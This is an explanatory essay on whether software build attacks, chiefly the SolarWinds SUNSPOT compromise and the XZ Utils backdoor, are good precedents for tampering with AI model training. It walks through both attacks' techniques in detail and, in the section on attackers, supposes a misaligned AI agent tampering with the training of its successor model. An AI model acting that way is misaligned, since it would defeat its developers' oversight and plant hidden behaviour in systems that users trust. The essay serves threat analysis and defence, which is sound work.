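# Software build compromises as precedents for tampering with AI model training

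## How software is built and how an AI model is trained

A software build is the automated process that turns the code programmers write into a program that computers can run. In a build compromise, an attacker tampers with that process, or with the files it uses, so that the finished program contains something its programmers never approved. Two such attacks are standard references in computer security. In the SolarWinds attack of 2019–2020, intruders altered a product while the company's own machines were compiling it. In the XZ Utils case of 2021–2024, a maintainer who had earned the project's trust released, under a valid signature, a version containing a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that serves whoever planted it and stays dormant in ordinary use.

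Companies train AI models through a broadly similar process. People write code and gather data, computers run the code on the data for weeks or months, and the result is a large file that many others rely on without checking. The more alike the two processes are in detail, the more useful the software attacks are for judging the risk of tampering with AI training.

### From source to an installed program

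Suppose a programmer writes a small program that copies a user's files to a backup server every night. It begins as source, a few hundred lines of text that anyone who knows the programming language can read. SLSA is a set of security guidelines that the software industry agreed on. Its *Build* terminology defines source as material that people directly wrote or reviewed, and traces a program's origins no further back than that. The programmer keeps the source in a repository, which stores it and records every change and who made it. A second programmer reads each change before it goes in, a step called code review.

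A build machine then fetches the accepted source, along with any ready-made libraries the program needs, and runs a compiler, which translates the source into the numerical instructions that a processor executes. The finished product of a build is called an artifact. (In SLSA, the word covers any fixed piece of data.) The build pipeline is the set of machines, scripts and accounts used to turn source into a published artifact.

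The build is the only link between the source code a reviewer reads and the artifact, a separate file, that a user runs. A specialist can slowly work out what compiled instructions do, but hardly any users try. Even projects that publish their source for others to build often release it as a tarball, a packaged archive that can differ from the public repository. SLSA classifies such an archive as a package because some process had to produce it from the real source.

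To detect changes to a file after the build, publishers use hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. Say the backup program reads a settings file containing a single character, where 1 means "encrypt the files before sending them" and 2 means "send them as they are". SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters:

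```
file containing 1:  6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b
file containing 2:  d4735e3a265e16eee03f59718b9b5d03019c07d8b6c51f90da3a666eec13ab35
```

The files differ by one character, but their hashes have no visible resemblance. Anyone who knows the correct hash can detect a change by computing the hash of a downloaded copy and comparing the two. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, and random guessing would take about 2^256 attempts.

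But an attacker who can replace the program on a download page can probably also replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature addresses this problem. The publisher computes it from the file's hash using a private key that only the publisher holds. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to make one. According to *Digital Signatures*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterward. It does not show whether anyone tampered with the file before it was signed.

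An update program on the user's computer downloads the artifact, checks its signature against a public key the program already has, and installs the artifact. Some build systems also issue a provenance record, a signed statement of which source, machine and steps produced the artifact. The user typically doesn't look at any of this. The programmer, the reviewer and the build machine are trusted parties, meaning people or systems whose output others accept without checking independently.

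### From collected text to deployed weights

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine what the model does. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such model, with 16 billion weights, was made, in enough detail to follow the process from start to finish.

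The developers first assembled 7.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, mathematics and computer code from open collections. In pre-training, the training code feeds the model a stretch of this text, computes how much probability the model gives to the token that comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. It repeats this until the data runs out. The developers then trained the model on roughly 100 billion more tokens weighted towards science and reasoning, an intermediate stage they call mid-training. They also extended the length of text the model can handle at once from about 4,000 to about 64,000 tokens.

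The result can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training changes that. Liu and colleagues did it in three stages:

- supervised fine-tuning, which trains on worked examples of requests and good answers;
- direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers where one is better than the other;
- reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training code rewards the ones that score well, here mainly for following instructions.

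Post-training uses far less data than pre-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) estimates that Olmo 3, another model whose developers publish their methods, used about 23.7 terabytes of text for pre-training and 180 gigabytes, under one per cent as much, for post-training.

During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights. Unlike a half-compiled program, a checkpoint is usually a working model. Liu and colleagues released one from the end of each of six stages. Other projects save them much more often. The training runs behind *SwaFlow* (2026), an open suite of experimental language models, saved a state every 20 billion tokens, and anyone can resume training from the states its developers released.

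Hashes work on checkpoints as they do on programs, because both are files. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared published models in the OLMo 2 family with their saved checkpoints. The main published version of the 13-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model was identical to the checkpoint from step 360 of its training. For the one-billion-parameter base model, the hashes of the published files did not match those of the checkpoint named in the project's documentation. The mismatch may well have a mundane explanation, but a hash comparison can't show why two files differ.

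Finally, the developer deploys the weights, either by loading them onto its own servers or by publishing them for download. It often converts them first, for example by quantisation, which stores each number with less precision so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. The converted file has a new hash but often keeps the old name. Liu and colleagues point out that the developers of leading proprietary models do not release the weights. Their customers send text and receive text back, so they have no file whose hash they could check.

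### Where the two processes match

Engineers at large AI companies have compared training a model to building software. Google (2023) wrote on its security blog that a machine-learning training process "can be thought of as a 'build'". Slides by Maruseac (2024) on securing the AI supply chain match "build" with "training" and "artifact" with "model", but also list differences, including that data, code, settings and models are "intertwined".

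| Software | AI training | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Training code and settings | Close. People write both and can read both. |
| Source code | Training data | **Weak.** Developers collect most of it and read almost none of it. |
| Code review | Code review, plus automatic filtering of data | **Weak** for the data. A filter applies a rule; nobody reads each item. |
| Build | Pre-training and post-training | **Weak.** A build can give the same file every time; training usually does not. |
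| Intermediate build files | Checkpoints | Partial. A checkpoint is itself a usable model. |
| Artifact (program file) | Final weights | **Weak.** Specialists can trace a program's instructions, but not a model's behaviour from its numbers. |
| Hash and signature | Hash and signature | Close. Both work on any file. |
| Installation | Deployment | **Weak** for proprietary models, whose users never hold the file. |

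Training data is probably the hardest entry to classify. It shapes the artifact as source code does, but it fails SLSA's test that people should have written or reviewed it as source. People wrote much of it, but not as instructions for building a model. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pre-training data for its smaller model. One person reading nonstop at 400 tokens a minute would need about 28,000 years to read that, so a reviewer who approves a training run is approving the code, the settings and a description of the data.

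The order in which a model sees its training data affects the final weights, so the order is also an input to the build. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the developers ran mid-training twice with the data shuffled differently, then averaged the two sets of weights. This is an accepted way to get a better model, but averaging the bytes of two compiled programs would produce an unusable file. The difference suggests that "build" describes the mechanics of training only loosely.

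In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) argue that building software and training a model differ most in the artifact produced. They distinguish symbolic artifacts, such as training scripts, whose behaviour follows from logic that people can inspect, from trained artifacts, such as checkpoints, whose behaviour inspection alone cannot reveal. An analyst can take apart a suspicious program, but there is no comparably dependable procedure for weights, so assessing them depends more on knowing how they were produced.

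That in turn requires knowing what went in. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that developers record the data sets and their versions, the training scripts, the software environment, settings such as random seeds, the type of chip and its drivers, and the logs. Outsiders rarely get even the data and the training scripts. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examined what developers disclosed about pre-training in 41 model releases. Of the 27 open-weight releases, whose weights anyone may download, none disclosed enough to replicate the data or gave access to the training code. All 14 releases in its open-source group did both. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a release that discloses about as much as any, including code, data and the checkpoints from each post-training stage, so that others can retrace the work.

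### Three kinds of attacker

The people who might tamper with a build or a training run become trusted in different ways, and a defence that stops one may not stop another.

An intruder is an outsider who takes over a machine that others trust. The SolarWinds attack is the standard example. According to SLSA, the attacker compromised the build platform and installed an implant that injected malicious behaviour during each build. No one at the company had to cooperate, so stronger protection of the machine is at least the right kind of defence.

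An infiltrator is an outsider who earns trust and then abuses it, as the XZ Utils attacker did by helping to run the project. Passwords and firewalls don't stop infiltrators once the project has willingly given them access.

A genuine insider at an AI developer is a member of staff who joined for ordinary reasons and has access as part of the job. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe insiders as employees with legitimate access who may have been recruited by a foreign intelligence service or may act out of ideology or grievance. They rate an insider attack as moderately likely, and less likely than an attack by a nation-state, though the two categories overlap when a state recruits an employee. Researchers who work on training can directly reach the data, the pipeline and the weights. Executives may have authority to override security controls, which is harder to guard against.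 SLSA aims to reduce insider risk within an organisation that its customers trust, and does not address organisations that set out to produce malicious software. A chief executive who orders a backdoor does not fit neatly into either case.

Some insiders may be AI systems. Banerjee and Aarne count misaligned AI agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, as a separate threat because a model that helps write training code could tamper with the training of its successor. Such an agent has much the same access as an employee.

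Neither SolarWinds nor XZ Utils involved a genuine insider, though other software attacks have. SLSA lists one in which a contractor with access to the repository of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, inserted code that redirected funds to the contractor. Applying lessons from SolarWinds and XZ Utils to an AI developer's own staff assumes that a check which failed against someone with stolen or fraudulent access would also fail against someone with legitimate access. That seems a safe assumption about the check itself, because employees have at least as much access and often know where the monitoring is weak. Deterrence is different, because an employer knows who its employees are and can call the police.

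### The argument from precedent

The case for treating the software attacks as a warning about AI, and for copying the response to them, rests on three premises.

1. Training an AI model is a kind of build.
2. AI developers rely on the checks that failed for software, namely code review and the builder's own signature.
3. The remedy that works for software carries over to training. That remedy is the reproducible build, which gives an identical artifact every time, so that independent parties can repeat it and compare results.

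The warning comes from premises 1 and 2 together. Only premise 3 includes a cure, so someone could accept the warning and still think that no such cure exists.

The table partly supports premise 1. Building software and training a model follow the same broad outline, but their data and finished artifacts are poor matches. These differences matter only if they affect the points at which the software attacks happened.

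The reliance on signatures in premise 2 is easy to document. Google (2025) launched a stable version of a model-signing library with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer that lets users verify that a model is exactly the one its developers created. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) notes that NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. Yet OpenSSF, the industry foundation behind this signing work, observes that nothing indicates whether a model uploaded to a public hub matches what its developers intended during training. AI developers also test the behaviour of finished models, but Banerjee and Aarne think such tests are unlikely to uncover a backdoor when the testers cannot also examine the weights.

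Specialists disagree most about premise 3. Banerjee and Aarne call training runs that auditors could replicate exactly a "promising direction" for research. Cesarano and Monperrus hold that reproducible builds do not transfer to AI systems. They argue that two runs of the same training procedure on the same equipment produce different weights, so a mismatch between hashes would not prove tampering.

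## The SolarWinds attack on the build machine

In the SolarWinds attack, unlike the other software attack behind this argument, intruders tampered with the build itself. SolarWinds is a company in Austin, Texas, whose flagship product, Orion, helps technical staff monitor and manage the computers on their organisation's network. In the spring of 2020, the company sent Orion customers an update that contained a backdoor. WHYY's *A 'worst nightmare' cyberattack* describes the update as routine, of the kind that fixes bugs and improves performance.

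Investigators gave similar names to two pieces of malicious software. SUNSPOT ran on SolarWinds' build machine and altered Orion while the machine was compiling it. SUNBURST is the backdoor that SUNSPOT inserted, and it ran on customers' machines.

Most of the public record comes from SolarWinds and CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped with the investigation. SolarWinds had an obvious interest in presenting the attack as too sophisticated to stop. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates publicly traded companies, gave a much less flattering account when it sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) quotes internal emails and messages at length. The SEC permanently dropped the case in November 2025 "in the exercise of its discretion" (SEC, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025).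 Claims that rest on the complaint alone remain allegations because no trial tested them.

### Entry and rehearsal

Accounts of the attack usually begin on 4 September 2019, a date that Krebs on Security (2021) took from SolarWinds' first public timeline. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, published in January 2021, dated the earliest suspicious activity found so far to September 2019. By May, according to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, investigators had evidence that the intruders had been in the company's development environment and email for at least nine months before October 2019. That puts the break-in at about January 2019 or earlier.

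How the intruders got in is less clear. SolarWinds narrowed the possibilities to an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or tricking an employee, but did not choose between them. The SEC alleged that in January 2019 the intruders used stolen credentials, on a device SolarWinds did not manage, to connect to the private network that staff used for remote work. A network engineer had reported this weakness in June 2018 and warned that August that such a device could "basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late". The SEC allowed that the intruders might have got in earlier by another route.

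The intruders spent much of 2019 learning how the company worked. SolarWinds believes they gathered files containing source code for Orion and other products, though it could not recover the files to confirm this. They also read staff email and, according to the SEC, took about seven million messages from more than 70 employees, most of them after the first trial of the attack. The SEC also alleged that they used administrator accounts to switch off antivirus software. Some of this was presumably ordinary espionage, but the intruders could hardly have designed SUNSPOT without knowing which files made up Orion and how the company compiled them.

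The intruders tested the method before using it. SolarWinds believes that small modifications in the October 2019 release of Orion were meant to test whether they could insert code into a build. TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019* reports that the test insertions continued through November, which may be why the SEC dated the trial run to that month. The test code was harmless, and it reached customers without anyone noticing.

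About three months later, the intruders were ready to insert the real backdoor. According to its timestamp, the copy of SUNSPOT that investigators recovered was compiled on 20 February 2020. SolarWinds describes the tool used from that day as an updated version, so the intruders probably used an earlier version for the trial.

### How SUNSPOT altered Orion

The fullest description of the tool is CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, based on the analysis of a SolarWinds build server. SUNSPOT exploited the short interval in every build when the source files are on the build machine's disk but the compiler has not yet read all of them. Anyone who can change a file in that interval can change the product without changing the repository.

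The tool worked in this order:

1. **Start with the machine.** A scheduled task launched SUNSPOT each time the build machine started up. Its file name resembled that of an ordinary Windows component.
2. **Watch for the compiler.** Every second, SUNSPOT went through the list of running programs, looking for the Microsoft build tool that SolarWinds used to compile Orion.
3. **Check which product is being built.** When it found the build tool, SUNSPOT read from the computer's memory the command that had started it. It went ahead only if the command pointed to the Orion project.
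4. **Check the source file.** SUNSPOT computed the hash of one particular Orion source file and compared it with the hash of the version its authors expected. It also checked the hash of the altered copy that it carried in encrypted form.
5. **Swap the files.** If both hashes matched, SUNSPOT backed up the original and put the altered copy in its place, under the same name.
6. **Let the build finish.** The compiler read the altered file like any other and produced a working copy of Orion with SUNBURST inside.
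7. **Put the original back.** Once the build tool had exited, SUNSPOT restored the original file and deleted the backup.

The altered source code was in the project only during a build. SolarWinds concluded that the intruders never modified its source repository. The attack left behind the compiled software, SUNSPOT itself, and an encrypted log that SUNSPOT named to look like a log from the software company VMware.

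SolarWinds then signed the finished product and released it as usual. (A later section discusses what the valid signature meant.) In December 2020, The Hacker News (2020) reported that the security firm ReversingLabs had concluded that someone modified the source of an Orion library directly, and that SolarWinds's own process compiled, signed and delivered the result. This was correct but incomplete. Only the evidence from the build server, published the following month, showed that the modification had happened there and not in the repository.

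The intruders also wrote their change to the file to attract little attention. They added a few lines to an existing Orion function to start the backdoor in the background and discard any error this caused. The backdoor's code had no comments and used bland names, and some of its text was scrambled. CrowdStrike thought the intruders had probably cleaned the code before loading it into SUNSPOT, since it looked much like code that an analyst recovers from a compiled program.

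### Why a failed build was so dangerous

Much of SUNSPOT's design was meant to avoid breaking builds. Security software was perhaps a smaller worry for the attackers. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told SC Media, in *Sunspot malware scoured servers for SolarWinds builds that it could weaponize*, that build servers often run without security tools because the tools can slow builds down. But developers pay close attention to whether a build succeeds, and a failed one might have led them to SUNSPOT. Oliver Tavakoli of the security company Vectra said in the same article that when a build fails, an engineer is assigned to find out why.

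The hash check in step 4 was probably meant to prevent build errors that could expose SUNSPOT. The altered source file was based on one version of the original, which programmers could change at any time. Suppose a programmer had since renamed a function in the original and updated the rest of Orion to match. The altered copy would still use the old name, so the compiler would stop with an error. An engineer who then opened the file would find nothing wrong, because SUNSPOT would already have restored the original, and might inspect the machine more closely. With the check in place, SUNSPOT left unfamiliar versions alone, and the build finished without the altered code. The attackers evidently preferred missing a build to causing an error in one.

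SUNSPOT also checked the altered copy after decrypting it, because a failed decryption would otherwise have replaced a source file with garbage.

Even when a build succeeds, the compiler can print warnings about code that is valid but looks questionable. A new warning about lines that nobody at SolarWinds had written could have exposed the attack. So the intruders placed an instruction before their additions to turn warnings off, and another after them to turn warnings back on. This kept warnings about the additions out of the build logs, but CrowdStrike noted that it also gave analysts a hint about which parts of the file the intruders had edited.

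The attackers also planned for stopping the tool. Killing SUNSPOT in the middle of a swap could have left the source half altered and caused the kind of error they were trying to avoid. It seems they could instead signal SUNSPOT to finish any swap in progress and then exit. The encrypted log recorded failures by step, including any failure to restore the original file.

The same method could work against software other than Orion. SUNSPOT could replace several files, though the recovered copy replaced only one, and Meyers thought its builders could easily adapt it to other compilers and products. They would still have to learn the new target's build process as thoroughly as they had learned Orion's. SolarWinds warned that its old build process was common throughout the industry. It has since started building its software in three separate environments and comparing the results.

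### What reached the customers

According to the SEC, the intruders put a backdoor called SUNBURST into three builds of Orion. SolarWinds released the affected versions between March and June 2020. In June the intruders removed SUNBURST from the company's systems, so later builds were clean, but customers who had installed an affected version still had the backdoor.

On a customer's server, SUNBURST tried to contact a machine that the intruders controlled. It disguised this traffic as legitimate, and the intruders used servers in the United States, which made the connections look less suspicious. If a customer interested them, they could use this connection to install more malware, such as TEARDROP, and then try to get past the customer's remaining defences.

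The most commonly cited figure for the attack, 18,000, is SolarWinds' upper estimate of how many customers downloaded an affected version. The company estimated that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST. Some customers never installed the version they downloaded. Others installed it on servers with no internet connection, where SUNBURST could not reach the intruders. SolarWinds inferred from a sample of internet address look-ups that only a very small proportion of the rest had any contact with the intruders' server.

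The US government's count was slightly higher. According to SecurityWeek, it was roughly 100 private companies and nine federal agencies whose systems the attackers had targeted. The SEC also put the number at about 100 customers. Earlier reports gave more than 250, but the later figures are close enough to one another to trust the order of magnitude. By any of these later figures, the attackers followed up on well under one per cent of the customers who downloaded the backdoor.

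The attackers chose valuable targets. Krebs on Security reported that investigators had found TEARDROP at places including the departments of Commerce, Energy, Treasury and Justice and the administrative office of the federal courts. FireEye, the security company that first disclosed the attack, also found victims in consulting, technology, telecommunications and resource extraction across North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, according to Krebs on Security's *U.S. Treasury, Commerce Depts. Hacked Through SolarWinds Compromise* (2020). In a statement quoted by TechTarget, US officials described the operation as an intelligence-gathering effort.

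### Two warnings and a discovery

The first known warning came while SolarWinds was still distributing affected versions of Orion. In late May 2020, the US Department of Justice noticed unusual traffic from a server running a trial copy of the software, according to Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023), which draws on reporting by *Wired*. The software was communicating with an unfamiliar outside system. The department asked SolarWinds to investigate but did not grasp how significant this was.

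According to the SEC, SolarWinds traced the traffic to a component of Orion called the BusinessLayer and established that the software was trying to send out information about the network it was on. CrowdStrike later found that the source file that SUNSPOT replaced belonged to the same component. SolarWinds had therefore traced the traffic to the right part of the product about six months before anyone identified the backdoor. But it did not find the cause, even though the customer and two outside security companies took part in the investigation. Brown thought at the time that an attacker might already be on the customer's system, or that someone might be studying Orion for use in larger attacks.

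In October a second customer, a security company, reported that the BusinessLayer had contacted a website and downloaded a malicious file. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds employees saw the resemblance to the earlier case and discussed it in a group chat on 5 November. On a call later that day, the customer asked whether SolarWinds had seen Orion behave like this before. An employee said no and messaged a colleague, "Well I just lied." SolarWinds had scored each incident at the lowest level of its response plan, which did not require anyone to tell the chief executive.

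Specialists who spoke to SC Media in January 2021 disagreed about whether these were missed opportunities. Tavakoli thought it would have been hard to see a pattern in two cases among what were probably hundreds of customer enquiries. Brandon Hoffman of the security company Netenrich thought that SolarWinds should have detected the attack if the two cases were related to it. If the SEC's account is accurate, employees did see the pattern, which considerably weakens Tavakoli's defence. But they could see that the two incidents were alike without knowing what had caused either one. The failed investigation in the summer suggests that even people who were looking for the cause could miss it.

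FireEye succeeded by starting from a breach of its own systems, which it discovered in late 2020. It identified Orion as the likely way in. According to the SEC's complaint, which does not name the firm but evidently means FireEye, the firm's analysts took the compiled Orion code apart and found the malicious part within days. On 12 December, according to the complaint, they told SolarWinds' chief executive and showed the code to Brown, who almost immediately connected it with both earlier incidents.

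The attack became public on 13 December. Stubbs and Satter reported for Reuters that the Department of Homeland Security issued an emergency order the same day to disconnect the software. By then, almost ten months had passed since the intruders began inserting SUNBURST, and about fourteen since their first test. SolarWinds and CrowdStrike published their findings about SUNSPOT on 11 January 2021.

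US officials suspected Russia from the start, but Russia denied any connection, and CrowdStrike declined to link the malware to any known group. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Sunspot’ Malware Used to Insert Backdoor Into SolarWinds Product*, the security company Kaspersky found similarities between SUNBURST and an older backdoor that others had attributed to a Russian espionage group, but could not tell whether the same people had written both. The Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response* records that on 15 April 2021 the US government formally attributed the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, and announced sanctions.

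## The XZ Utils backdoor and its trusted maintainer

The XZ Utils attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, gained the right to change and publish the software by doing useful work for its maintainer, the person in charge of the project. Nobody has established who Tan was, or whether several people shared the name. The SolarWinds intruders had no such right over Orion, so they altered it secretly on the company's build machine.

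The evidence is much fuller than for SolarWinds because XZ Utils is an open-source project with public code and discussions. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, gives a dated account. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) analyses 1,020 commits (recorded changes to the code) and 307 mailing-list messages. The main gap is the private conversation between Tan and the maintainer, Lasse Collin. Collin has published a review of Tan's commits and a short statement, *xz backdoor*, on the project's Tukaani website. His promised article on how the backdoor got into the releases was taking much longer than he expected.

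### How a compression library reached the login service

XZ Utils compresses files without losing any data. Collin and others designed its file format between 2005 and 2008, and Linux systems came to use it widely, including for the kernel. Much of the compression is done by a library called liblzma, which other programs can also load.

The attacker's target was a different program, OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers. Its server component, sshd, waits for connections and checks whether each user is allowed in. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma. Linux distributions introduced the link between them. These are organisations such as Debian and Fedora that collect thousands of programs, build them and publish them as a complete operating system.

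On many distributions, a program called systemd starts the other programs and tracks which ones are running. Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora had modified sshd, the login service, to notify systemd when it was ready. To do this, the modified sshd loaded a systemd library, which in turn loaded liblzma. Code in a library runs inside whatever program loads it, with that program's privileges, so anyone who controlled liblzma could run code inside sshd, even though sshd had no files to compress. Arch, Gentoo and NixOS had not modified sshd in this way, so their versions did not load liblzma through systemd.

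Przymus and Durieux think the attacker probably chose XZ Utils because of this link. It also helped that the project was quiet, with a single developer and about ten active people in its chat channel.

### From first patch to release rights

Tan sent the project a first patch, or proposed change, on 29 October 2021, which added a file of settings for text editors. A second patch, a month later, fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. Collin first accepted a patch from Tan in February 2022. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) reports no known malicious content in these early contributions.

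On 22 April 2022, someone using the name Jigar Kumar complained on the mailing list that one of Tan's patches had not been merged. Collin had already accepted four others. On 19 May a second newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow and said Tan had been helping privately and might have a bigger role in future.

The messages then became harsher. Kumar wrote on 7 June that there would be no progress without a new maintainer and that the current one had lost interest. Collin replied the next day, "I haven't lost interest but my ability to care has been fairly limited", citing long-term mental health problems, among other things, and pointing out that XZ was an unpaid hobby project. A week later, Kumar accused Collin of choking the project. Ens expressed sympathy about Collin's health and suggested handing over at least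 one version of XZ to someone else. On 29 June, Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

These messages are on record, and Tan or an accomplice probably wrote them, but that is unproven. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses had never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in stolen data. They also never appeared on the mailing list again. Cox concludes that the accounts were probably fakes, created to push Collin into giving Tan more control. Przymus and Durieux also describe them as puppet accounts but found no direct link between any of them.

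It is also unclear how much the pressure mattered. Cox concludes that it worked, but Collin had mentioned a bigger role for Tan on 19 May, before the harshest messages. Perhaps the campaign only hastened a handover that Collin, an overworked volunteer, already wanted.

Tan's authority grew in small steps. By the end of September 2022, Tan was announcing plans for the next release. In November, Collin redirected bug reports to an address that reached both of them and named Tan as a maintainer. On 30 December, Tan added a batch of changes directly to the repository, so Tan had commit rights by then. Cox dates the first release that Tan built to 18 March 2023, while Przymus and Durieux date it to December 2022. They also say that Tan created the project's organisation account on GitHub, which hosted its code, while Cox says that Tan joined that account in October.

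Most of what Tan did was ordinary maintenance. Przymus and Durieux found that Tan contributed more documentation and translations than source code. Tan also answered questions, handled bug reports and reviewed other people's changes. Collin remained involved throughout. He later published a review of Tan's commits through Tukaani. It marks most of them "OK" and records cases where Collin corrected Tan's work, reversed it, or gave in after Tan kept insisting.

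A few changes from 2023 look more suspicious in hindsight. In March, Tan became the contact for bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests open-source software. In June, a contributor called Hans Jansen proposed a feature that lets liblzma choose the fastest version of a function for the computer's processor. Collin reworked the patches and Tan merged them. The backdoor later depended on this feature. In July, Tan turned the feature off in the OSS-Fuzz tests, giving a technical reason that may have been genuine.

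### The two halves of the backdoor

The attacker split the backdoor between the public repository and the release tarball. The code in the repository did nothing by itself, and the tarball contained the instruction that activated it.

The repository half consisted of two test files, which Tan added on 23 February 2024. A compression library needs many such files, including damaged ones, to check that it handles bad input properly. They are not readable text. A note in the test folder, written long before Tan arrived, explained that people had made many of the files by hand and that no better source for them existed. Tan's two files contained scrambled scripts and a piece of ready-compiled code. In *The xz attack shell script* (2024), Cox remarks that the attacker seemed merely to be adding a few new tests. (A later section considers whether reviewers could have noticed.)

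The other half was an altered copy of a standard file that helps configure a build. Like many projects, XZ Utils put such files in its release tarballs but not in its repository, so that users did not have to generate them. An extra file in the tarball was therefore normal. The attacker had also raised the file's version number and updated its copyright date. Tan made and signed the tarballs for version 5.6.0, released on 24 February, and version 5.6.1, released on 9 March. Collin confirmed in his statement that the trigger was never in the repository.

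When a distribution started to build XZ Utils from one of these tarballs, the altered file extracted a script from the first test file, and that script unpacked another from the second. The second script checked that the build was for Linux on 64-bit Intel or AMD processors, used particular build tools, and was producing a package in the format of Debian or of Red Hat, the company behind Fedora. If all these conditions were met, it changed the build instructions so that the hidden compiled code became part of liblzma. Andres Freund, the programmer who discovered the backdoor, thought the packaging condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

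The same version of XZ Utils could therefore give different results:

| Who builds it | Hidden code present? | Trigger present? | Resulting library |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer using the repository | Yes | No | Clean |
| A user compiling the tarball by hand | Yes | Yes, but it stops | Clean |
| Debian or Fedora packaging the tarball | Yes | Yes | Backdoored |

The malicious instructions came with the source, so the distributions' own machines carried them out. Unlike SUNSPOT, the attack therefore did not require access to anyone's build machine. A later section covers whether rebuilding would have exposed the attack.

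### What the backdoor allowed

The backdoor took effect each time sshd started. The attacker's code replaced the code that chooses the fastest version of a function, which runs before the system locks the table that tells a program where to find its functions. The attacker's code could therefore still change the table, and it replaced the entry for a function that sshd uses to check cryptographic signatures during a login.

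From then on, the attacker's code ran whenever sshd called that function. It checked the data the visitor sent for a hidden command, and acted only if the command came from someone with a particular private key. Other people's logins went ahead as usual. According to Przymus and Durieux, the holder of the key could run code before sshd checked who was connecting, or log in with any password.

Anyone who finds an ordinary security flaw can use it, but nobody could have used this backdoor without the private key. Nobody has reported seeing the attacker use it. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* notes that it is therefore unknown what code the attacker planned to run.

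The attacker seems to have planned to maintain the backdoor for some time. Version 5.6.1 added a way to load new scripts from future test files, so the backdoor could be updated without changing the existing files. Tan also sabotaged a check for Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a program can do, by adding a stray character to a build file. The change affected the xz program, not the library that sshd loaded, and its purpose is unclear.

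### Five weeks in circulation

Once 5.6.0 was out, Tan tried to get distributions to adopt it. Debian added the release to its unstable version on 26 February, and the next day Tan began emailing a Fedora developer to have it included in Fedora 40.

On 29 February, a developer proposed that systemd's library should stop loading liblzma automatically, which would apparently have cut the backdoor's route into sshd. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that the attacker hurried after learning of this change. The proposal came five days after the release of XZ Utils 5.6.0, so it cannot have prompted that release, but systemd's developers had already mentioned the idea in late January. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* argues that the attacker would have found another route if this one had been closed.

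The second problem was a fault in the backdoor. On 4 March, users of Red Hat's distributions began to see errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. The errors pointed to the function through which the backdoor started. On 8 March, Tan published a supposed fix, which Cox calls a misdirection. The next day, Tan fixed the fault by replacing the two test files, saying that the originals contained random data and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce.

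Version 5.6.1 followed within hours. On 25 March, Hans Jansen reappeared and asked Debian to adopt it, and other unfamiliar accounts supported the request. Debian adopted it two days later. On 28 March, Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same.

### How Andres Freund found it

Freund was a Microsoft engineer who worked on the database PostgreSQL. By his own account, he was not a security researcher. His report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), describes odd symptoms he noticed over several weeks on machines running Debian's unstable version. Logins through sshd were using a lot of processor time, and Valgrind was reporting errors in liblzma.

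An attempt to log in as a nonexistent user took about 0.3 seconds with a clean library and 0.8 seconds with the backdoored one. The backdoor spent most of the extra time searching the computer's memory for the functions it needed.

The slowdown disappeared when Freund first started sshd by hand, because the backdoor stayed inactive if it found signs of certain debugging tools or of an ordinary terminal session. Freund worked out how to recreate the conditions it needed to run, recorded the processor's steps with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for the point where the two recordings diverged.

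Freund at first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package, but the malicious code came from XZ Utils itself. Freund considered that an intruder might have taken over Tan's computer, but thought this less likely because Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. On 28 March, Freund privately warned Debian and a mailing list for distributions' security teams. The public warning followed on 29 March, almost five weeks after the release of 5.6.0.

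By then, the backdoored versions had reached Debian unstable and testing, Fedora Rawhide, the Fedora 40 beta and openSUSE Tumbleweed, which receives new software continuously. Linux Compatible also lists security notices from Kali, Arch and Gentoo, although sshd on Arch and Gentoo did not load liblzma. The backdoor had not reached the stable versions of Debian or Red Hat's commercial system, which most organisations would run on their servers. An article on Schneier on Security put it weeks away from both. Przymus and Durieux think Tan timed the attack to fit the two systems' release schedules.

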